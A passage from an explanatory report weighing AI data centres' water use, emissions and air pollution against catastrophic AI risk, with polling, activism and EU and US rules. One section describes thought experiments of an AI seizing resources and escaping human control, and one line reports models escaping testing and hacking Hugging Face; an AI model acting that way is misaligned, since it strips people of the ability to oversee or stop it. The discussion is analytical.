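- Data centres reduced a water supply that people couldn't quickly replace.
- The shortage disrupted something that reached beyond the local river basin, such as electricity, food or politics.
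- That disruption made the next shortage worse or harder to manage.
- A separate shock hit before society recovered.

Water use could contribute to a sudden catastrophe most directly through the electricity supply. In a hot drought, power stations that run short of cooling water produce less electricity just when data centres need the most cooling. If the grid then failed, water utilities could lose power for their pumps. This feedback loop is real, but data centres would be only one of many causes of such a failure, and grid operators can disconnect large customers to protect everyone else.

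Local harm could also become more serious through politics. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that communities in Johor, a major data-centre hub in Malaysia, protested in February 2026 over AI's water use. If officials repeatedly ignored such complaints, people might trust them less in a later emergency. But protests can lead to better rules, which would make society more resilient.

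Chin classifies environmental risk from AI as linear, meaning that the harm follows a direct path without feedback loops or cascades. He classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear. If he is right about water, using more of it does more damage but is unlikely to start a cascade. The two routes above are exceptions in principle, though neither seems likely to turn a recovery into a collapse.

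### Nine doublings

Another argument for ranking water higher is that AI is growing exponentially, so its tiny share of water use could soon become a huge one. If data centres account for 0.2% of American water consumption, they would need about nine doublings to consume as much as the whole country does today, or just under eight on the higher estimate of 0.5%.

How long this would take depends on the growth rate. Bluefield Research, a consultancy, expects the water used to generate data centres' electricity to rise from 54 billion gallons in 2025 to 91 billion in 2030. Its count is narrower than Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's. Data centres' electricity use is growing faster. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, about 3% of global demand and nearly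 double the 2025 figure. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres' share of the country's electricity to rise from 4.7% in 2024 to 11.8% in 2030.

| What is growing | Growth | Time to double | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water used for data centres' electricity (Bluefield Research) | 54 to 91 billion gallons, 2025 to 2030 | 6.6 years | 60 years |
| Data-centre electricity, world (International Energy Agency) | 485 to 950 TWh, 2025 to 2030 | 5.2 years | 46 years |
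| Data-centre electricity, US (Smith and colleagues) | 192 to 649 TWh, 2024 to 2030 | 3.4 years | 31 years |
| Electricity for AI-focused data centres, world, at the 2025 rate (International Energy Agency) | 50% a year | 1.7 years | 15 years |

Even the fastest of these rates couldn't last for nine doublings, because data centres would run short of electricity first. They used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. If their water and electricity use grew at the same rate, they would need the country's entire 2023 electricity supply after about four and a half doublings. Their share of water would then be only 4.5%. Nine doublings would take more than 22 times the 2023 electricity supply. The International Energy Agency finds that shortages of grid connections, memory chips and other equipment make the most aggressive near-term forecasts less likely.

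Companies would also change how they cool their data centres. At $2 per cubic metre, an AI data centre that evaporates 1.8 litres per kWh spends about 0.4 cents on water for each kWh. If dry cooling needed 10% more electricity, it would add 1.3 cents at the average commercial price of 13 cents per kWh. Dry cooling would therefore become cheaper once water cost more than about $7 per cubic metre, ignoring equipment costs. Today's water prices give companies little reason to switch, but a developer in a dry region might have to switch or build somewhere wetter because the utility won't supply the water.

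The growth argument is much stronger for a single town. Google's share of the water in The Dalles rose from 12% to nearly 40% in 13 years. If that share doubled again, with no new supply, it would reach about 80%. Prices and planning can prevent this too, but the city has far less time to act than the country.

### Carbon emissions

A data centre's electricity use can contribute to large-scale harm more clearly than its water use can, because burning fuel for power releases carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet and stays in the atmosphere for centuries. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that most of a data centre's emissions come from the power stations that supply it, so they depend on which fuels the grid burns.

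The International Energy Agency projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the global power sector's total. *Energy, Water Use and Pollution of AI and Data Centers* (Borenstein, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the United Nations University of 399 million tonnes by 2030. The two organisations expect almost the same electricity use in 2030, so most of the gap probably comes from how quickly they expect the grid to get cleaner.

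The social cost of carbon is economists' estimate, in dollars, of the total future damage from one extra tonne of emissions. At $190 a tonne, 350 million tonnes would do about $67 billion of damage. At $50, another estimate the US government has used, the damage would be $17.5 billion. Most of the damage would come long after the emissions, and people all over the world would bear it.

Muller used these prices to estimate the damage from powering about 2,800 American data centres in 2025. He estimated each one's electricity use, applied the average emission rates of its regional grid, and valued the greenhouse gases and air pollution separately. The total was $24.6 billion, about 80% of it from greenhouse gases. With the lower carbon price, the total fell to $9.9 billion. Replacing all the water for the same amount of electricity would cost about $2.5 billion, a tenth of Muller's main estimate.

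At $24.6 billion a year, the damage would pass Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in five years, though most of it would occur after their 2030 cut-off. Cryptocurrency mining caused a quarter of the damage, and Muller attributed only 15% of the total, or $3.7 billion, to AI. If AI used between a quarter and a third of the electricity that didn't go to cryptocurrency, its share would be $4.6 billion to $6.2 billion.

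Muller compares this damage with AI's possible benefits. If AI raised American economic output by 0.5%, the $3.7 billion in damage would equal 2.4% of the gain. That is a reasonable argument that AI is worth its emissions overall, but the people who gain from higher output aren't necessarily the ones harmed by the pollution.

AI's carbon emissions contribute to climate change, which is a global harm, but they are only a small part of its cause. Cutting them to zero would only slightly reduce the probability of a climate catastrophe. Even so, Masley, the best-known sceptic of concerns about AI's water use, accepts that data centres will add meaningfully to America's carbon emissions.

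### Deaths from air pollution

Burning fuel also releases pollutants that kill people much sooner. The most harmful are fine particles, which can pass through the lungs into the blood and cause heart disease and strokes. Some come directly from the fire, while others form when gases such as nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide react in the air, often hundreds of miles downwind.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate of the damage from data centres in *Health-Informed Computing*, first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. They divided the country into 14 electricity regions and assigned data centres a share of each region's power-station emissions equal to their share of its electricity demand, so 5% of the demand meant 5% of the emissions. They also included backup diesel generators, assuming that these emitted 10% of what their permits allow.

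They then entered the emissions into COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency. COBRA estimates where the pollution travels, how many people it makes ill or kills, and the dollar value of that harm.

| Scenario | Data-centre electricity | Deaths a year | Health cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, low growth | 325 TWh | 705 | $11.7 billion |
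| 2028, high growth | 580 TWh | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

News stories often quote the figure of more than $20 billion, which depends on the high-growth scenario. Smith and colleagues now expect American data centres to use 464 TWh in 2028. Linear interpolation between the two scenarios gives about 1,000 deaths and $17 billion at that level of electricity use.

Masley finds the paper "easy to misread". The billions of dollars are mostly the value that COBRA places on early deaths, rather than hospital bills. The deaths are also statistical. If 150,000 people each face an extra 0.001% risk of dying, the model counts 1.5 deaths, but nobody can identify the victims. Masley notes that outdoor air pollution from all sources kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so the 433 deaths attributed to data centres in 2023 were about 0.5% of the total. He doesn't expect data centres to become a major national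 air-quality problem.

Han and colleagues largely agree about the national scale, calling the impact modest and putting it at 1.31% of the health costs of burning fuel in power stations, factories and buildings. They are more concerned about its distribution, because the cost per household in the worst-affected county is about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

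Muller's lower estimate is another reason to think the figure may be too high. He put the cost of air pollution alone at $4.6 billion in 2025, when he estimated that data centres used 251 TWh. Per unit of electricity, that is about half of what Han and colleagues found for 2023. The two studies used different health models, and Muller excluded diesel generators and non-fatal illness. He also used recent measurements of power stations' main pollutants, whereas COBRA's emissions data reflect the regulations in force in May 2018.

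Masley also objects that COBRA gives the death of an 89-year-old the same value as that of a 30-year-old. People who die from fine particles lose about three to four years of life on average. If a sudden disaster killed people of all ages, and they lost an average of 35 years each, the years of life lost to ten years of data-centre pollution would be only a tenth of the expected loss from a 1% chance of a million deaths. The two harms are still equal if every death counts the same, and both ways of counting are defensible.

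These harms are easier to reduce than you might expect from the numbers. Han and colleagues simulated shifting one company's computing among its 13 American sites, towards places and times where electricity did less damage to health. This cut the estimated health cost by about a quarter and slightly reduced electricity costs and emissions.

### One data centre's turbines

National averages can hide severe local pollution, especially when a data centre generates its own electricity. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre runs on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the turbines. Between April and July 2026, levels within five kilometres were about 50% higher than in the previous two years. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 American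 urban locations in any year since 2020.

About 116,000 people live in the resulting hotspot. Three-quarters of them are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The hotspot has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. More recent research on how particles affect mortality would raise the estimate to 8.5 deaths. Neither number includes childhood asthma, ozone or the particles that the turbines emit directly. About 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, and half occur more than 150 kilometres from the turbines.

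If the turbines ran for 12 years at the lower rate, they would kill more than 50 people, but California's definition of a catastrophe requires a single incident. The toll is also far smaller than that of the disasters on most lists of catastrophic AI risks. Nearly all the damage comes from turbines without equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and installing it would prevent most of the deaths.

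EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* examines 550 data centres with environmental permits. About 4 million people live within a mile of them, disproportionately in communities of colour. Air pollution is higher around these sites, but data centres are often near motorways and factories, so they may not be the cause. Still, any pollution they add falls on people who already breathe dirtier air, which matters to anyone who gives more weight to harm to disadvantaged groups.

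### When an AI takes the resources

Kasirzadeh describes two famous scenarios of AI catastrophe that also involve enormous resource use. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips eliminates humans so that they can't switch it off, or turns their bodies into paperclips. In the other, which a textbook attributes to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

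Both scenarios depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal. More computing power could also make an AI more capable, which would help it obtain still more. It might also take water, since supercomputers need cooling.

In these scenarios, the catastrophe is the loss of control, and the resource use is one of its effects. If an AI seized a country's reservoirs, the main problem would be that nobody could make it give them back. An AI seeking only metal and using no water could be just as dangerous. In Chin's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out with no resource shortage involved.

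Data centres use water today because people decided to build them and utilities agreed to supply them. A utility can cut off the supply, and a council can refuse permission for the next data centre. Cooling that uses less water would reduce the harm to a town's supply, but it would not stop an AI that had escaped human control.

The two problems could overlap if people gradually lost the practical ability to refuse. Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control begins with AI replacing human workers and ends with people losing their autonomy. If a town's hospital, power grid and employers all relied on AI running in the local data centre, officials might not dare to cut off the data centre's water during a drought. That danger would come from the town's dependence on AI, so it would remain even if the data centre used very little water.

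## Does attention to one kind of risk take attention from the other?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people less worried about AI's present harms, according to three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. No published experiment seems to have tested whether talk of data-centre water use makes people less worried about a catastrophe. People can worry about both at once, so a trade-off is more plausible for money, staff and legislators' time, which are limited. There is little evidence on those, and some of it shows both kinds of work growing together.

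### Two complaints about distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* replied in June that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies assess extreme risks, discusses that editorial and a *Washington Post* article from the following week that quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded "closer to a religion than research".

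A UK House of Lords committee also warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears distract them from more immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the committee still accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

The opposite complaint is that talk of water use distracts from catastrophic risks. Masley dismisses the water issue but is very worried about advanced AI. He argues that public attention is scarce, and that a politician who supports a moratorium (a temporary ban on new data centres) may get credit for "doing something about AI". A later politician who wants to regulate the most capable models would then seem to be proposing an unnecessary second law.

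He also thinks exaggerated water claims discredit AI's critics, because serious people may assume that warnings about advanced AI are equally careless. People who believe AI is pure waste may never consider that it could be powerful enough to be dangerous. He is unsure about all this, and thinks the backlash against data centres is between neutral and mildly harmful for AI safety.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, make a version of both complaints. They think the greatest danger from AI is the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies, and that both the focus on data centres and "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence" obscure that danger. What counts as a distraction depends on what someone already thinks is most important, so this dispute is partly about the size of the risks.

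*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the causal claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. For example, some critics claim that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

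The complaint that concern about water draws attention away from more severe AI risks has the same gaps. Rapid construction of data centres could make people worry more about both water and powerful AI. And a person who spends an evening at a meeting about a local data centre might not otherwise have spent it reading about risks such as bioweapons.

### What happens when people read about extinction

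Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

One group of participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

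The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would probably still pass the usual 5% test by luck.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
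|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

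The headlines made people more worried about existential risks, and most of the ratings for immediate harms rose slightly or stayed about the same. The exception was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, with a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A similar fall in the third experiment would have been evidence of distraction, but that experiment found a small rise, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, but the experiment can't exclude a much smaller one.

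All the groups were more worried about immediate harms than existential risks to begin with. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely, but thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened.

These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which a frightening story about the future makes people care less about the present. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. The ratings also didn't force anyone to choose between the two kinds of risk, so a person could give both 9 out of 10 and still sign a petition about only one.

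*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as support for a general rule that concern about one AI risk rarely displaces concern about another. That rule is broader than the data support, because Hoes and Gilardi tested for displacement in only one direction. People might also react differently to water, which many already think of as a local issue.

Other studies that could have helped left out the environment. Clearer Thinking, which surveyed people about a long list of AI worries in October 2025, acknowledges that its list omitted data centres' effects on local communities and AI's use of energy and water. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes research on public opinion about data centres as still limited. Researchers could test the reverse effect fairly easily by showing randomly chosen people headlines about data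 centres' water use, then asking them to rate catastrophic risks and divide an imaginary budget between the two problems.

### What the polls can show

Concern about AI's environmental effects has risen quickly. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 3,424 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC and the University of Chicago. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults in July and August.

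| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | "Extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impacts | 41% (2025) | 53% |
| AP-NORC | AI will do more to hurt than help the environment | 33% (2025) | 47% |
| Pew | Data centres are "mostly bad" for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% |
| Pew | "Mostly bad" for home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Pew | "Mostly bad" for people's quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
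| Pew | "Mostly bad" for local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Pew | "Mostly bad" for local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

The AP-NORC margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, so the changes are too large to be sampling noise. Concern rose most among adults under 30, from 38% to 60%. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that Democrats account for much of the increase. Most adults were also at least somewhat concerned about data centres' effects on local water supplies, electricity prices and power cuts. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their local area, and that 48% of all Americans strongly opposed it.

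None of these questions can reveal a trade-off with concern about catastrophic risk. Suppose two towns each have 100 people, of whom 50 worry about water and 50 worry about catastrophe. In the first town, 40 people worry about both, while in the second only ten do. A poll that reported each worry separately would give the same results for both towns, so it couldn't show whether people who worry about one risk are less likely to worry about the other. Even the overlap wouldn't show that one worry had caused or prevented the other, since some people worry about most things.

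Questions that force people to choose reveal more about their priorities. Saeri and colleagues, for example, let experts name no more than three top concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also forced a choice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

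Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners who want strong rules on AI should talk about harms close to people's lives. They didn't include a message about the environment, so the test doesn't show whether a message about water use would have done better than one about extinction. The test also forced people to choose between messages, so the jobs message could win every comparison without making anyone less concerned about extinction.

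### Why water?

*Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, an essay in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accepts that AI's water use is a non-issue and discusses why people worry about it anyway. It attributes the worry partly to water being what political scientists call a valence issue, where nearly everyone is on the same side. Critics don't have to convince people that drought is bad, whereas they do have to argue about fair use when they attack AI over copyright.

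The essay also argues that criticising water use brings moral status in progressive circles that distrust wealth and professional success, and requires no knowledge of how AI works. Water is easy to picture, while electricity and intellectual property are abstract. Finally, people tend to assume that every gallon a data centre uses comes directly from someone who is thirsty.

The point about concreteness has some support, since Trippenbach and colleagues also found that concrete messages worked better than abstract ones. A reader of the essay noticed the same pattern in older disputes. Protesters against oil pipelines adopted the slogan "water is life", and Nestlé drew great anger for bottling water in Michigan, where water is plentiful.

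The argument about status is much weaker. The essay offers no data for it and attributes the worry mainly to young people, progressive activists and AI ethicists. Age and party seem to matter, but more than half the country shares the worry, so it can't be mostly a contest for status among progressives.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, and the essay concedes that motives "matter little if the argument is sound". Its explanation therefore depends on the premise that the water use is harmless, which is much more accurate for the United States as a whole than for The Dalles, where Google takes so much of the supply. A resident there might find water easy to picture, enjoy being on the right side, and still be correct about the reservoir.

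People can explain away the fear of extinction the same way. The critics in the *Washington Post* compared that fear to a religion, and The Algorithmic Bridge calls the water critique "quasi-religious". Neither comparison helps anyone estimate the chance of a pandemic or the level of an aquifer. Masley admits that his own views on the backlash might come from wanting it to fit his beliefs about AI safety.

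The essay makes one testable claim, that better facts won't change critics' minds. Researchers could give some people accurate figures on water use and see whether their concern falls. Until someone does this, it is hard to tell whether critics are stubborn or haven't heard the correction.

### Can a local dispute lead to wider AI politics?

Some campaigners see resource disputes as a way to bring people into AI politics. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes protesters in El Paso, Texas, suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan as the beginnings of a working-class coalition. It treats a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI rather than the final goal. In The New Republic's *Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, the organiser Astra Taylor argues that the issue gives Democrats a chance to appeal to rural residents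 and Republicans, partly because companies build without local people's knowledge or consent.

The best evidence for this argument comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of sessions in July and August, in which participants reacted continuously to a script. The script covered current problems first, including data centres and jobs, then catastrophic risks, then regulation.

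In the first round, the script's section on catastrophe cited warnings from AI executives, which didn't persuade conservatives. In the second round, it described how OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, and participants of both ideologies took the danger much more seriously. At the least, talking about data centres first didn't stop people from worrying about catastrophe afterwards.

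Engagious didn't test a script that left out current problems, so we can't tell whether mentioning data centres helped. The hacking story may account for most of the effect. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction.

Some evidence also suggests that concern about data centres doesn't spread to AI in general without encouragement. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites a poll by the news site Heatmap, which found that water and electricity use were the most persuasive arguments against data centres. Masley points to Heatmap polling in which very few opponents gave reasons related to AI safety when answering in their own words. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets the disputes as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life. Both views could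 be right, since someone can worry about AI taking their job without thinking about rogue AI.

An alliance built on local concerns can also be hard to direct. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues that local campaigns succeed because they aren't identifiably left- or right-wing. It warns that a proposed national pause, with its language about redistribution and climate justice, could undermine their success. On the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls moratoriums a "strategic blunder" that would probably concentrate wealth further.

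A policy may not last if people support it for mistaken reasons. If people support limits on AI because they think it is draining the country's rivers, a company can weaken that support by correcting the numbers or changing how it cools its data centers. Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the chip maker Nvidia claimed its latest technology could largely address concerns about water. Anyone who accepted that claim and had opposed AI only because of its water use would have no reason to keep opposing it, even if the models had become dangerous.

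Mistaken policies can also last too long. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) accuses AI's opponents of testing messages to find whatever alarms people, and says that environmental messages work better than messages about extinction. He cites nuclear power as a warning, arguing that exaggerated fears held back construction and led to millions of early deaths from the pollution of other fuels. Ng is an AI researcher who wants faster development, so he has a stake in the outcome, but the nuclear example is a fair reason to care whether a popular argument is true.

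The policy might also do little about the larger danger. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. Companies train the most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Schneier and Sanders describe a project in Saline Township, Michigan, that officials rejected, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let it go ahead.

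These objections apply only to water campaigns that rely on false or irrelevant arguments. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, told Axios that public attention had forced companies to rethink their water and energy use and become more open about it. A campaign for metering and a drought plan doesn't need an exaggerated national figure, and it can succeed without slowing AI.

### Money, staff and legislative time

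*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These resources are more strictly limited than concern is. For example, an organisation with ten researchers can't have all of them work full-time on both bioweapons and groundwater.

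One early sign runs against the claim that concern about extinction draws funding from other work. In August 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against AI bias. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. A single organisation's grants can't show what would have happened without the statement, but they don't fit the idea that funders stopped supporting work on present harms.

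Money also goes to disputing claims about AI's water use. Faster, Please!'s *A deep-dive on data centers* describes Masley as an independent writer with support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. If that money could have paid for safety research, exaggerated water claims have diverted a small amount from AI safety by creating errors to correct. Election spending is far larger. Schneier and Sanders report that political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars in one New York congressional primary on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety. The public's interest in water evidently didn't stop the companies' allies from fighting over catastrophic risk.

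Staff time is harder to trace. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide from an AI policy group, covers water, air pollution and noise. Its writers couldn't spend the same hours on frontier models, but people with expertise in local pollution might not have worked on those anyway. The clearest case of an institution choosing between the two kinds of risk is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which dropped the environment to concentrate on emerging risks.

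Governments have limited time for AI, and the evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether attention to catastrophic risks reduces attention to other harms. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic or existential ones. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced that October, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. An international summit has reason to concentrate on global dangers, so its agenda is weaker evidence that other harms are being neglected than a national government's agenda would be.

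In June 2026, Seattle's council paused applications for large data centres, which came close to what Masley fears. One member, Debora Juarez, said, "This is Seattle's position on AI and data centers", according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). But city councils mainly control land and local services, so the council probably wouldn't otherwise have spent that time on rules for dangerous models.

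State legislatures and Congress can deal with both kinds of risk, so a trade-off is more likely there. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 15 states that have considered data center pauses. New York adopted a pause on some permits and a law on frontier AI within a few months of each other, so one government can do both. But its governor signed the frontier AI law first, so New York doesn't show whether a state that began with a moratorium would still have the will to regulate AI models.

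## Which rules govern data-centre water, inside and outside AI law?

Water rights, utility contracts and planning rules govern nearly all data-centre water use. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how much energy their general-purpose models consume, but it has no equivalent rule for water. Utah passed a law in 2026 that makes large new data centres report the water they take, whether or not they run AI.

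How officials classify a harm affects who has to deal with it. California's frontier AI law makes developers plan for models that could help someone make a weapon. Limits on a data centre's water use come from the people who grant water rights, approve buildings and run the water supply, and they usually have no say over which models the centre runs.

### Energy and water in the EU AI Act

Article 1 of the AI Act includes environmental protection among the law's aims. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. None of the Act's main provisions on resource use, given below, mentions water.

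| Provision | What it does | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Requires a record of each general-purpose model's "known or estimated energy consumption" | Model developers |
| Article 40 | Calls for technical standards on AI's use of energy and other resources | The Commission and standards bodies |
| Article 95 | Encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability, among other subjects | Nobody has to sign |
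| Article 112 | Requires a review of progress on energy-efficiency standards by August 2028 | The Commission |

A developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption can estimate it from the computing power it used. The EU's AI Office can demand the record, and *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 alert from the law firm White & Case, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But Annex XI doesn't require the developer to publish the figure. Annex XII, which covers what developers must tell companies that build products on their models, doesn't include energy, so a company choosing between models might never see how much energy each one uses.

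Energy also appears in the criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. White & Case thinks this gives developers a reason to use less energy. That incentive is probably weak, because the Act lists training energy only as a way to estimate how much computing a model needed.

*Article 40* of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering water. It says that standards should deal with high-risk AI systems' consumption of "energy and of other resources", which could include water. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, it mentions only energy-efficient development. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, names water as something AI needs in large amounts, but says the detailed requirements don't exist yet because standards bodies haven't delivered the standards.

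The Commission is also studying how to measure AI's energy use and emissions and may create a label for them, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the 2028 review must consider whether binding energy-efficiency measures are needed. Rivero Silva, Chinarro Vadillo and Prieto Andrés (2025) concluded in a law journal that the Act has no direct way to limit energy consumption or reduce water footprints. The 2026 amendments didn't change that.

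### Permits, contracts and prices

A company that pumps its own water usually needs a permit or a water right, which limits how much it can take. In Utah, for example, the state engineer can act against anyone who uses water without a right or breaks the terms of one. But the Water Foundation reports that municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water. For most sites, the utility's own water rights therefore set the upper limit, and the data centre's contract with the utility matters more. A contract can cap daily use, require the data centre to use recycled wastewater, or let the utility reduce the supply during a drought.

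Ordinary water prices can fail to cover the cost of serving a data centre, because customers often pay for the volume they use and not for the capacity the utility has to keep ready. One Wisconsin data centre, for example, expects to average 23,000 gallons a day but wants a peak supply of 700,000. At $2 per cubic metre, it would pay about $64,000 a year for the water it uses. At the rate a company agreed to pay in Leesburg, Virginia, 700,000 gallons a day of capacity would cost about $27 million, more than 400 years of those bills. The Leesburg payment also covered sewers, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a utility might charge separately for peak capacity.

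Several states have passed laws to stop other customers from paying these costs. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026) describes one law that protects households and small businesses from costs created by large energy users, and another that strengthens groundwater protection and water-use reporting. The Miami Herald reported that Florida's governor signed a law in May 2026 and promised that residents wouldn't face higher electricity bills or scarcer water because of AI.

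Planning and environmental reviews happen before construction, when it is still easy to change the cooling system or the location. The Western States Water Council (2026), which represents western state governments on water policy, describes several approaches, including reviews of the cumulative impact on a watershed. These reviews are useful because data centres often cluster. If five each apply for 2% of a town's water, an official who considers each application alone may approve all five without noticing that they add up to 10%.

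MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that South Carolina and Kansas were considering bills to require closed-loop cooling in data centres. This would protect the local water supply but could increase water use at power stations.

### What European data centres must report

The EU regulates data centres' water reporting under its energy efficiency law, separately from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. By 15 May each year, the operator must send a European database figures for the previous calendar year, including:

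- the total amount of water that entered the site
- how much of it was drinking water
- the energy used by the whole site and by its computing equipment

The database uses these figures to calculate the site's water usage effectiveness. The calculation is based on the water entering the site, so the result is closer to a measure of withdrawal than of consumption. The regulation doesn't require operators to report peak daily use or the water that power stations consume.

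National governments can see the figures for each site in their territory, but must keep them confidential. The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. A resident of a dry Spanish town could find out how much water Spain's reporting data centres used in total, but not how much the data centre next door used. Compliance has also been poor. According to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*, only about a third of operators had submitted complete data.

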